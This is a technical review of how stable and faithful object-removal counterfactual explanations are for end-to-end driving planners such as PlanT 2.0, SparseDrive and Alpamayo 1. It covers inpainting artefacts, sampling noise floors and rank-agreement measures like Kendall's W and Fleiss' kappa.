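# Stability of Counterfactual Explanations and Attribution in End-to-End Driving Models

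## Explaining a driving decision by removing objects

Engineers train an end-to-end driving model as a whole, instead of part by part, to turn sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. When such a model slows a car down, the planned path alone does not show which objects in view caused it to do so. One way to find out is to delete a single object from the scene, run the model again with everything else unchanged, and measure how far the planned path moves. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by describing what the model would have done if the input had differed in a stated way. Repeating this for each object in turn gives an attribution, a list of scores for how much each object influenced the output.

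An accident investigator or a safety assessor could use such a list, provided it doesn't change between runs without good reason. The stability of an explanation is how far it stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Research on this question in driving is new, and most of the direct evidence comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

### From camera to planned path

Self-driving cars conventionally have a modular design, with separate programs to detect objects, locate the car, plan its path and control it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the trade-off between this design and an end-to-end model. Engineers can trace a modular system's error to the program that made it, but errors also pass from one program to the next and accumulate. An end-to-end model has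 no hand-built interfaces between programs, so it also lacks the points where a person could inspect its workings.

The planner is the model, or the part of it, that outputs the car's future path and speed. The output is usually a series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed moments in the near future. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that outputs 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading.

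Most of these models learn by imitation. At each recorded moment a training program compares the model's waypoints with the ones an expert driver actually followed, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *PlanT*, use this main objective, with $W = 4$ waypoints:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\lVert \mathbf{w}_w - \mathbf{w}_w^{\text{expert}}\rVert_1$$

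Directly matching an expert's recorded choices is called behaviour cloning. The expert can be a rule-based program in a simulator, as it was for PlanT, which trained on about 95 hours of driving. It can also be people driving real cars, as in NVIDIA's dataset of 80,000 hours from 25 countries.

The formula contains the expert's path but not the expert's reasons for taking it. If pedestrians in the recordings step out mostly when the car ahead is already braking, a model that responds to the pedestrian and one that responds to the brake lights will have nearly the same loss. NVIDIA tried to address this with 700,000 video segments labelled with the causes of each driving decision, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and receives rewards for good ones. One of the rewards checks that the model's written reasoning agrees with its path. But the check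 compares manoeuvres (the text mentions slowing, the path slows) and not causes, so a path that slows for the brake lights can pass with a text about the pedestrian. Finding out which of the two the path depends on requires changing the scene.

### Where an object sits inside the model

How to delete an object depends on the form in which the model holds it, and here designs differ a great deal.

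Removing a vehicle is simple in PlanT because the model's input is a list with a row for each nearby vehicle, and deleting the row removes the vehicle. Each row contains six numbers, which give the vehicle's speed, position (two numbers), orientation, and size (two numbers). Segments of the route have rows of the same kind. Strictly speaking, PlanT is a planner and not a full end-to-end model, since in the main experiments the rows come straight from the simulator. Renz and colleagues also ran it with a perception module that produces the rows from camera and lidar data.

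*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which converts camera images into a grid of features laid out as a bird's-eye view of the street. From this grid it extracts agent queries, vectors that each represent one detected road user. Another vector represents the car itself. These vectors exchange information, and the model combines the car's vector with a command such as "turn left" to form the plan query. Before decoding the waypoints from this query, the model also updates it with information directly from the grid. Information about a cyclist therefore reaches the plan by at least two routes, and deleting the cyclist's agent query leaves the direct route from the grid open.

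*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drops the dense grid and keeps a feature vector and a box for each road user. Deleting a road user's vector and box can still leave some of its influence on the plan, because the vector for the self-driving car starts out as an average over the front camera's feature map. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage, since obstacles that the detector misses can still influence the plan. SparseDrive also scores several candidate paths, sets the score to zero where it predicts a collision, and picks the path with the highest score. Removing an object can therefore make the planned path jump even when the scores barely change, because a different candidate may now score highest.

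A vision-language-action model for driving is built on a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and also outputs a trajectory. Alpamayo 1, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reasoning text, and then produces the trajectory. Its trajectory decoder starts with random numbers and refines them in ten small steps into accelerations and curvatures, which determine the waypoints. Because the start is random, the same scene can give a different trajectory on each run. The model also has no row or query for each object that could be deleted, so removing an object means editing the camera images.

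### One street, one object fewer

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing. A pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, a van is parked on the right, and a cyclist is waiting on the far pavement. The planner outputs three waypoints, at one, two and three seconds. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in the real method.

| Object removed | Planned distance ahead at 1, 2 and 3 s | Average shift | Final shift |
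|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 9, 10 m | – | – |
| Pedestrian | 7, 14, 21 m | 5.7 m | 11 m |
| Parked van | 6, 9, 10 m, but 0.3 m closer to the kerb | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Cyclist | 6.1, 9.1, 10.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |

With the pedestrian gone, the car drives on. Without the van it holds slightly further right. Written out, the removal score of object $i$ in scene $x$ is the average distance between the plan with the object and the plan without it:

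$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \mathbf{p}_t(x_{-i}) - \mathbf{p}_t(x)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $x_{-i}$ is the scene with object $i$ deleted. Sorting the objects by $s_i$ gives the ranking of causes.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied this score to Alpamayo 1 on 210 street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Because the model's paths are random draws, they sampled several per scene and compared the mean paths. They call the average shift AD and the shift at the last waypoint FD. They had a sound reason to use the mean, since comparing only the best-matching pair of paths would reward chance matches. But the mean can miss an object's influence. If a planner passes an obstacle on the left in half its draws and on the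 right in the other half, and goes straight once the obstacle is gone, the mean path runs down the middle both times. The obstacle then scores close to zero even though it affected every draw.

Renz and colleagues had already used another version of the score in 2022, on a comparison model called PlanCNN, adding up the coordinate differences between waypoints instead of the straight-line distances. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) measure planned speed and path separately on PlanT 2.0, a successor to PlanT. PlanT 2.0's path points are one metre apart at any speed, so removing the pedestrian in the example could change the speed a lot without changing the path.

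A high score means that the plan is sensitive to the object, not that the object improved the plan. Panda and colleagues checked 2,975 removals against the path the recorded car took. In 49.3% of them, the best of the model's sampled paths was closer to the recorded path after the object was removed.

Object removal also differs from a search for the smallest change that alters a decision. In the example, that change might be the pedestrian standing half a metre further back. Many authors reserve the term "counterfactual explanation" for the result of such a search. Object removal instead applies an edit chosen in advance and measures the model's response.

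### Stable is not the same as faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what determines the model's output. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with stability, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

An explanation can be stable without identifying the objects that affect the driving. A rule that always picks the nearest object gives the same answer on every run and for every model, because it doesn't use the model at all. Attention weights can also be stable. These are the numbers that determine how much each input element contributes to another element's representation in a transformer network. PlanT 2.0 computes them in a single pass, so the same list of objects in the same order should produce the same weights each time. Yet Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found, over more than 80,000 simulated scenes, that rankings based on attention missed objects whose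 removal changed the driving and flagged others whose removal hardly changed it.

Conversely, explanations can be unstable under retraining and still be correct. If the same network is trained twice, one copy might learn to brake for pedestrians and the other for the brake lights of the car ahead. Correct explanations would then name the pedestrian for the first copy and the car for the second.

Whether an explanation is stable therefore does not settle whether it is correct. But when the model and the question are both fixed, there is one correct answer. For example, removing a particular pedestrian shifts a given model's mean path by a definite amount, so if two runs give estimates of that shift that differ by several metres, at least one of them is a bad estimate.

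### What can vary between two explanations

Disagreement can come from randomness in the explanation method. To remove a pedestrian from a photograph, software has to paint in the street behind, and a generative image editor may paint it differently each time. Arbitrary choices that should be harmless, such as the order of a model's input list, can also cause disagreement. PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to this order, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much its output changes when they shuffle the objects without removing any. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by at most 2.0 metres per second and the path by at most 1.5 metres. They treat these values as the noise floor and count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the speed or the path by more than that.

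The sampling seed is the random number that determines which trajectories a trained model draws, and it adds ordinary sampling error to the removal score. If individual paths scatter around the model's mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction, the gap between two independent averages of $K$ paths has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$ in each direction, even for identical scenes. With $\sigma = 1$ m and six paths, that is 0.58 m, and halving it takes 24 paths. Because a distance cannot be negative, these errors do not cancel out, and even an object with no influence gets a positive score. Objects with similar true scores can therefore easily swap ranks. When Panda and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 with three sampling seeds, most objects changed rank.

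In both cases the model has stayed the same, and disagreement is noise in the estimate. More draws, or more repetitions of the edit, should reduce the noise.

The training seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model. Different training runs on the same data may yield different results, which Atakishiyev and colleagues list among the safety problems of machine learning in cars. Two models trained with different seeds may actually rely on different objects, in which case an average of their explanations would describe neither model. The same applies to models with different architectures, or basic network designs, which can even represent an object in different forms.

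The difference may not be real, however, because explanations also vary between repeated runs on the same model. Concluding that retraining changed what a model relies on requires a larger gap between the two models than between repeated runs on one of them. It also requires using the same explanation method for both. Renz and colleagues compared PlanT with PlanCNN, which has the same training data and input information but a different architecture. They let a rule-based driver see only the vehicle that each planner ranked first. The driver kept 96.8% of its normal driving score with PlanT's choices and 82.8% with PlanCNN's. But they ranked vehicles by attention weights for PlanT and by object removal for PlanCNN, so these figures can't separate the effect of the planner from that of the ranking method.

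### Recorded scenes and simulated drives

Researchers evaluate driving models in two settings, and a removal score means something slightly different in each. In open-loop evaluation, the model plans from recorded data, and its plan has no effect on the next frame. The usual measure is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) notes that the prevailing end-to-end methods, including UniAD, commonly use nuScenes for open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, normally in a simulator, and each plan changes what the cameras see next. Renz and colleagues tested PlanT in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, where a bad decision leads to a collision or a blocked road. *Alpamayo-R1* reports both open-loop and closed-loop results and warns that good open-loop results do not necessarily carry over to closed-loop driving.

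The removal studies of Alpamayo 1 and PlanT 2.0 both compare single plans. Panda and colleagues used recorded frames and gave Alpamayo 1 one still image from the front camera with all other cameras blanked, which is much less input than NVIDIA designed it for. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez took their scenes from a running simulation, but they also scored each removal by the plan at a single moment. A real car replans long before it reaches its last waypoint, so a large shift six seconds ahead may never affect how the car moves, while a small shift that recurs in every frame can add up to a different drive. Removing a pedestrian for a whole simulated drive would capture these effects, but within a second or two the cars in the runs with and without the pedestrian would be in different places with different views, and the distance between them would no longer measure the response to the pedestrian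 alone.

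## Ways of removing an object and what each leaves behind

The removal score compares a scene that contains an object with the same scene without it. In practice, nobody can produce the second scene exactly. Most editing methods leave some trace of the object or introduce another change, so part of the measured shift in the planned path can come from the edit. The size of that part depends on whether the edit is made in the camera image, a simulator, a list of objects, or the network itself.

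### Covering the pixels

The simplest edit paints the object's pixels black. This removes its colour and texture but leaves a black shape with the object's outline, and the street images used to train a planner contain few such shapes. Blurring looks less odd, but *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images in pathology, notes that it obscures the underlying features without eliminating them. *IBO* also describes softer fills, such as the average pixel value, random values drawn from the rest of the image, or a mixture of the surrounding pixels and noise.

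A model can also mistake the covered patch for another object. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) shows vision-language models describing dogs or cows that were not in the picture after part of it was blurred or masked. If a vision-language-action model mistakes a blacked-out cyclist for an animal in the road, its planned path may hardly change, and the cyclist gets a low attribution score even if the original path depended on the cyclist.

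The shape of the covered area matters too. Goldshmidt (2025) tested three shapes in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, using models that answer questions about photographs: the object's exact outline, a full rectangle around the object, and a rectangle that left neighbouring objects visible. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of images in which the top-scored object was the one needed to answer the question. The second is how much the answer changed when that object was covered, on a scale based on text similarity.

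| Model | Exact outline | Full rectangle | Rectangle sparing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 / 24.8 | 53.2 / 30.3 | 60.6 / 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 / 22.7 | 58.1 / 29.1 | 67.5 / 25.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.3 / 20.7 | 43.9 / 24.0 | 49.8 / 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.8 / 22.7 | 50.8 / 25.9 | 52.7 / 25.8 |

The full rectangle changed the answers most on all four models, yet it found the right object less often than the rectangle that spared the neighbours. So a bigger change in the output doesn't mean a better removal. Goldshmidt also tried simply covering the largest object in each picture. That was the right object in only 22.7% of images, but covering it changed the answers by 23.7, about as much as covering the objects that the method had picked out. (GPT-4o chose the "right" objects, so the percentages measure agreement with one model's judgement.)

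Research on image classifiers shows that the fill affects the result. A common test of an attribution method is to blank the pixels the method ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the score falls both because information is lost and because scattered blank pixels look unnatural. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most relevant pixels first and once by deleting the least relevant first. The two rankings agreed better when a noisy mixture of neighbouring pixels filled the gaps than when a fixed colour did. Neither paper concerns road users, but both give reason to distrust a removal score based on a single fill.

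### Painting in the street behind

Generative inpainting replaces the object with a plausible background. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often fill the hole with a random new object, so in a street scene one van could replace another. Some developers therefore train dedicated removal tools on pairs of images with and without an object. These tools also learn to erase shadows and reflections, but only inside the area marked for editing, which usually excludes a pedestrian's shadow.

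Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough editing of this kind in driving, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested Alpamayo 1 (under the name Alpamayo-R1), its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and AutoVLA. For each scene, they chose the object that the model's reasoning text gave as a cause of its manoeuvre. A detector located the object, a segmentation program traced its outline, and a tracking program followed it through the later frames. They ran these steps separately for each camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand.

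To choose a removal tool, Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate edited images from three tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, RORem 3.65 and DiffuEraser 3.40. ObjectClear also scored much higher on the question about shadows, reflections and similar effects (4.67 against 3.44 and 3.21), probably because it can extend its edit beyond the marked area. Even so, they had to check the finished images and discard those that still showed traces of the object, such as a picture with the red glare of a car's taillights but no car.

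These ratings measure how the edits look to people, but a driving model may react to differences that no annotator notices. Manalu and colleagues did not report how the models respond to the output of the two rejected tools. One sign that the edits worked is that the models' new reasoning for the edited images no longer treated the removed object as present, but this result excludes the failed edits, which had already been discarded.

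ObjectClear also edits each frame separately, whereas DiffuEraser is a video tool designed to keep the background steady. If the filled-in street flickers between frames, a model that takes several frames as input could respond to the flicker as if it were movement. None of the four rating questions covered consistency over time.

### Other cameras, earlier frames and the car's own motion

Alpamayo 1 takes several frames from four cameras as input, so a pedestrian deleted from one image may still be visible in others. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,403 outlines to remove 164 objects from this model's input, an average of about 8.6 per object.

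Some planners also store features from earlier frames. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one that keeps bird's-eye-view features in a memory bank. For each new frame, it shifts the stored features to match the car's current position and merges them with the new ones. Deleting a cyclist from the current image therefore leaves the cyclist's earlier features in memory. To remove those too, an engineer would have to edit the earlier frames and rerun the model on the whole sequence.

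Removing an object from the image can leave a trace of it in the car's recorded motion. Manalu and colleagues left this motion unchanged when they removed an object. If the driver had already started braking for a pedestrian, the braking remains in the input after the pedestrian is removed, and the planner may continue it. Li and colleagues showed that a speed input can strongly affect their own planner. When they fixed it at zero, the waypoints bunched together and the car crept forward. When they fixed it at 10 metres per second, the waypoints spread out and the car accelerated. Removal scores may therefore be too low for objects the car had already begun to respond to. Rewriting the motion history would avoid this, but the edit would then change both the image and the motion history.

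### Deleting the object from a simulator or a list

A simulator can re-render the scene without the object, which also removes its shadow and reflection and keeps the camera views consistent. The reactions of other road users are harder to undo. A car that had stopped for a pedestrian remains stopped in the edited snapshot, for no visible reason. If the simulation continues, the car drives away, and the planner responds to its movement as well as to the missing pedestrian. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoided the problem of later movement by scoring single snapshots from CARLA.

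Like PlanT, PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects instead of camera images, so removing an object only meant deleting its entry. This is the cleanest kind of removal because no shadow or background needs repair, but it can also change the entries that remain. PlanT 2.0 adds to each entry a code that depends on the entry's place in the list. Unless the software leaves a gap, deleting the third of ten entries moves the last seven up one place and changes their codes.

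The noise floor that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured by shuffling the list allows for this effect, but with a threshold of 2.0 metres per second, an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second without changing its path counts as irrelevant. The threshold is probably stricter than it needs to be, because a full shuffle can move every entry by many places, while a deletion moves some of them by one.

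Deleting an entry also only works if the planner has no other source for the same information. The planner built by Li and colleagues receives a list of obstacles from the simulator in addition to the features it computes from cameras and lidar. When they set the whole obstacle list to zero, the driving score, which combines progress along the route with a penalty for infractions, fell from 95.30 to 94.86. Without the camera and lidar features, it fell to 51.66. More likely, removing the list made little difference because the camera and lidar features also contain the obstacle information. Li and colleagues instead took the result to mean that obstacle information matters little to the final plan. The planner's unfamiliarity with zeroed inputs probably doesn't explain either score, because random inputs were masked throughout training.

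### Zeroing an agent query

In planners that represent each road user by a vector, an engineer can overwrite the vector and leave the images unchanged. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET*, using SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames. They ran the full model once per frame and stored the detection results. Then, for each detected road user in turn, they set the feature vector to zero and reran only the final planning stage. This is fast and gives the same answer every time. They also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, which removes traces from earlier frames but also removes history the planner would normally use.

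As with any deleted query, information about the object survives in the image features, and some may also remain in the map and the other road users' vectors. A vector of zeros also doesn't mean "nobody there" to the network. A transformer's attention layer gives entry $j$, with score $a_j$, the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

An entry with a score of zero still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum, whereas an absent entry adds nothing. If three other entries also score zero, all four get a quarter of the weight; without the empty entry, the other three would get a third each. In a real planner, learned offsets and position codes change the exact numbers, but the zeroed entry still takes part. Guo and colleagues mention an average vector as an alternative to an empty one. The planner might process an average vector as a nondescript road user.

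Their results allow a rough check on this side effect. They classed road users as relevant if they could physically affect the car, judging by position, speed, type and detection confidence. Zeroing a relevant road user changed the plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the original, and zeroing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. If zeroing disturbed the planner much by itself, the second number should be larger. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that SparseDrive sometimes relies on things that cannot matter. The 0.048 could also include cases where the zeroed vector itself disturbed the planner, and it is inflated by taking the largest of several dozen values in each frame.

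### How Counter-nuScenes was made

Panda and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1 on Counter-nuScenes, a set of edited street images. To build it, they ran the object detector YOLOv8 on the front-camera images and kept the frame with the most detected objects from each drive. After cleaning the data, they sampled 210 of these frames, each with 6 to 32 objects. The segmentation model SAM2 turned the detector's boxes into exact outlines, and Google's Gemini image editor then removed one object at a time and filled in a background. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images, or about 15 per frame.

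Objects often overlap in the busiest frame of a drive, so removing one car may require the editor to invent the hidden half of another. The tight outlines exclude each object's shadow, so the edit may leave the shadow behind. Panda and colleagues do not describe a check of the finished images comparable to the one by Manalu and colleagues.

Panda and colleagues blanked the other cameras and used a single still image, so no trace of the removed object can remain in another view or an earlier frame. But this reduced input may itself change Alpamayo 1's plan, even before an object is removed. Panda and colleagues don't report the size of that change. Manalu and colleagues found that blanking all of this model's cameras moved its path by 3.24 m on average and its last waypoint by 9.44 m. They used different recordings, and the front camera stayed on in Counter-nuScenes, so the shift there is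 probably smaller. The removals themselves moved the path by an average of 0.35 m for cars and 0.66 m for buses, so the reduced input may well have changed the plan more than most of the removals did. With less information, the model might also depend more heavily on the one remaining image.

### Large objects or large edits

Panda and colleagues found that objects covering more pixels tended to get higher removal scores. Across all objects, the correlation between area and average path shift was weak ($r = 0.25$), with area accounting for only about 6% of the variation. The pattern looks stronger within scenes. Objects ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, those ranked second covered 13,932, and those below fifth place covered fewer than 5,000. Part of this decline occurs because only crowded frames have low ranks such as fifteenth, and objects in crowded frames tend to be small.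 That doesn't explain the gap between first and second place, since every frame has both, although a few very large buses could greatly raise the first-place average.

One explanation is that large objects matter more, because a vehicle looks large when it is close, and close vehicles constrain the path. The other is that large edits disturb the model more, because the editor has to fill in more of the street and is more likely to add a strange texture or a lane that was never there. Panda and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that photorealistic inpainting lets them attribute changes in the path to the object rather than to rendering artefacts. They base this argument on how the images look and report no experiment that tests it.

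Some of the paper's own results suggest that edit size alone does not explain how far the path moves. In one scene, a pedestrian ranked first although a car filled most of the picture. Traffic lights are small, but removing them moved the path by 0.48 m on average, more than removing cars did. Removing red lights moved it by 0.76 m on average and removing green ones by 0.23 m, although the edits must be about the same size. The colour comparison is less reliable, though, because any edit may easily set a car waiting at a red light in motion, and the colour was identifiable for only 119 of the 531 lights.

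*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) provides independent evidence that vision-language models are sensitive to object size, though it tested scene description rather than path planning. The study removed objects from 307 photographs and compared how people and 19 models described the results. The size of the missing object affected the models' descriptions more than the people's. Both groups saw the same edits, so flaws visible to people are unlikely to explain the gap, and Wen and colleagues report further checks that rule out inpainting artefacts. They excluded objects covering more than 30% of the picture because removing something that large makes the editor invent too much.

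The direct way to separate the two explanations is to inpaint an empty patch. For each removed object, the experimenter picks a patch of bare road or wall of the same size and shape in the same frame, repaints it with the same tool, and runs the planner again. If $s_i$ is the path shift from removing object $i$ and $e_i$ is the shift from repainting its empty counterpart, then $e_i$ is a noise floor for an edit of that size. If $e_i$ grows with area as fast as $s_i$ does, the size finding is an effect of the editing. If $e_i$ stays small for large patches, the objects are the better explanation. The patches should also match in position, because a flaw in the lane ahead could matter more than one on a building. Panda and colleagues report no such control. They maintain a second editing pipeline built from the open-source tools LaMa and FLUX Fill, but do not compare its rankings with Gemini's.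 None of the driving studies discussed here compares the rankings that two removal methods produce on the same model.

Manalu and colleagues applied this kind of control to text but not to images. When they altered a model's written reasoning, they subtracted the path shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. When they edited images, they compared the path shift with the shift caused by blanking the cameras, which gives an upper reference point but no lower one.

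*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, has the closest published control for image edits. It sent images through the same editor used to remove objects, but with an instruction to preserve everything. This changed the models' answers less than removing an object did. The control can detect the effect of small changes the editor makes across a whole picture, but not the effect of inventing a large piece of background, because no object is removed and there is no gap to fill.

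The same study automatically filtered out edited images if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the object named for removal. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one collection and 41.1% from the other passed all the filters. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a similar rule, requiring enough change inside the object's outline and little outside it. Filters like these could run on the existing Counter-nuScenes images without new edits. The empty-patch control would take more work, since the busiest frame of a drive has little empty street to repaint. To match the size of a bus, the experimenter might have to repaint a patch in a quieter frame of the same drive and measure the effect there.

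## Repeating the explanation on the same model

Alpamayo 1 draws its paths at random, so even a perfect edit can produce different explanations when repeated. Whether the resulting changes in the ranking matter depends on the size of the sampling error relative to the differences between objects.

### Comparing two sets of random paths

Chance enters Alpamayo 1 at two points. The model writes its reasoning text piece by piece, and it can pick each word at random from several likely ones. The trajectory decoder then draws its random starting numbers, $\mathbf{a}_0$. *Alpamayo-R1* gives each of the decoder's ten refinement steps, of size $\delta = 0.1$, as

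$$\mathbf{a}_{s+\delta} = \mathbf{a}_s + \delta\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{a}_s, \mathbf{o}, \mathbf{r})$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, $\mathbf{r}$ for the reasoning text, and $\mathbf{v}$ for the correction the network computes. The steps add no further randomness, so the images, motion, text and starting numbers together determine the path.

For this reason, the removal scores of Panda and colleagues compare averages of $K$ paths. Let $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_t$ be the average position at waypoint $t$ for the original image, and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_t^{(-i)}$ the average position after the removal of object $i$. The average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD) are then

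$$\mathrm{AD}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \bar{\mathbf{p}}_t^{(-i)} - \bar{\mathbf{p}}_t\right\rVert_2 \qquad \mathrm{FD}_i = \left\lVert \bar{\mathbf{p}}_T^{(-i)} - \bar{\mathbf{p}}_T\right\rVert_2$$

Panda and colleagues rank the objects in a scene by AD and use FD to break ties. AD can be large while FD is close to zero, for example when removing an object makes the car brake later but stop in the same place.

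Researchers who test trajectory forecasts often use the best of the $K$ samples instead of the mean, because a forecast deserves credit if one of its candidates comes true. For a removal score, this rule would hide real effects. Suppose that removing a van lets the car travel 1 m further on average, and that the end points of individual paths vary along the road with a standard deviation of 2 m. Six paths per image give 36 pairs, one from each image, and the closest pair of end points is typically about 10 cm apart. With 60 paths per image, the closest pair is about a millimetre apart. More sampling would therefore push the score towards zero, whereas the distance between the two means would settle at the true shift of 1 m.

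### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much the output changes when no object is removed. To measure it for Alpamayo 1, an experimenter would run the unedited image twice with different sampling seeds and compute AD between the two average paths. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured it for PlanT 2.0 by shuffling the object list.

If the positions at one waypoint follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, the expected distance between two averages of $K$ paths is

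$$\sigma\sqrt{\pi/K}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ m and six paths, this comes to 0.72 m.

If the true shift is $d$, the expected squared distance is $d^2 + 4\sigma^2/K$, so the shift and the noise add as squares. In the six-path example, an object with no influence gets a typical (root-mean-square) distance of 0.82 m, and an object that truly moves the path by 0.5 m gets 0.96 m. These scores are only 14 cm apart, and on any one run the object with no influence can easily score higher. An experimenter who knows $\sigma$ can remove the upward bias by subtracting $4\sigma^2/K$ from the squared distance, but the random scatter remains.

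The noise floor also differs from scene to scene. Suppose a car is waiting at a light, and in one draw out of ten the model plans to drive off, ending 20 m further on. A set of six draws contains no such path about half the time and exactly one about a third of the time, which moves the average end point by 3.3 m. On an unlucky run, any object in this scene, even an irrelevant one such as a litter bin, could get a final deviation of several metres. On an empty straight road, the same model's paths may differ by only a few centimetres. A single threshold for all scenes would be too lenient for the car at the light and too strict for the empty road.

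The threshold also has to account for the number of objects in the scene. If an experimenter calls an object influential when its score exceeds the scores from 95% of the unedited reruns, a scene with 14 objects that have no influence will produce 0.7 false alarms on average. At 99%, the average falls to 0.14.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose three runs on one scene rank a bus, a pedestrian, a traffic light and a parked car as follows.

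| Object | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum of ranks | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Traffic light | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Parked car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The strictest measure is the share of objects that keep their exact rank in every run. In this example, only the parked car does, so the share is 25%. An object's rank range is its worst rank minus its best, and the average range here is 1.

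Top-$k$ overlap compares which objects fill the first $k$ places, regardless of their order. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, express it as a Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the number of objects in both lists to the number in at least one. The top-two lists from runs 1 and 3 share only the bus and contain three different objects in total, so the distance is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$. For the top three, the distance is zero for every pair of runs, so the choice of $k$ alone can turn partial disagreement into perfect agreement.

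Fleiss' kappa corrects top-$k$ agreement for luck. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, use it to compare explanations from different driving-scene models, but it works equally well for repeated runs of one model. Each run sorts every object into "top $k$" or "not top $k$". With $P_o$ as the average share of pairs of runs that agree about an object, and $P_e$ as the share expected from chance,

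$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For the top two, all three pairs of runs agree about the bus and the parked car. Of the three pairs, one agrees about the pedestrian and one about the light, so $P_o = 0.67$. With $P_e = 0.5$, kappa is 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

Kendall's $W$ uses the whole ranking. For $m$ runs and $n$ objects,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

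where $S$ measures how far the rank sums lie from their average. The average here is 7.5, so $S = 3.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 4.5^2 = 35$ and $W = 420/540 = 0.78$. A value of 1 would mean three identical rankings. The same three runs thus give a fairly high $W$, although only one object in four keeps its exact rank and the first place changes hands. For an accident investigator who wants to know the main cause, the change at the top is the important fact, and $W$ gives it no special weight.

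Random rankings can score above zero on both kappa and $W$. They give an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three runs. Spieker and colleagues describe a $W$ of 0 as the sign of essentially random rankings, which is nearly right for their large groups of models. Their version of kappa assumes a uniform chance distribution, which makes $P_e$ one half for two categories. In a scene with 14 objects, two random top-three lists agree about 66% of the objects, mostly because both leave them out, so their kappa would be about 0.33. Any of these measures is easier to interpret next to the value that random rankings would produce for the same numbers of objects and runs.

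### Three seeds on Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 three times over the Counter-nuScenes images, with the seeds 42, 7 and 123. The seeds control sampling, so the weights stayed the same. NVIDIA's sample code for a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, sets the seed after loading the trained weights and before generating a trajectory.

The last column of the table below shows roughly what three random rankings of 14 objects would give. Fourteen is close to the average number of objects per scene.

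| Measure | By AD | By FD | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank kept, all objects | 5.7% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Rank shift of at most 2, all objects | 34.1% | 35.2% | 9–11% |
| Exact rank kept, top-3 objects | 14.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% |
| Still in the top 3 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 4.6% |
| Mean rank range | 4.69 | 4.64 | 7.0 |

(The paper's text attaches the 14.6% and 16.0% to objects that remain in the top three, but its table lists them as exact ranks kept.)

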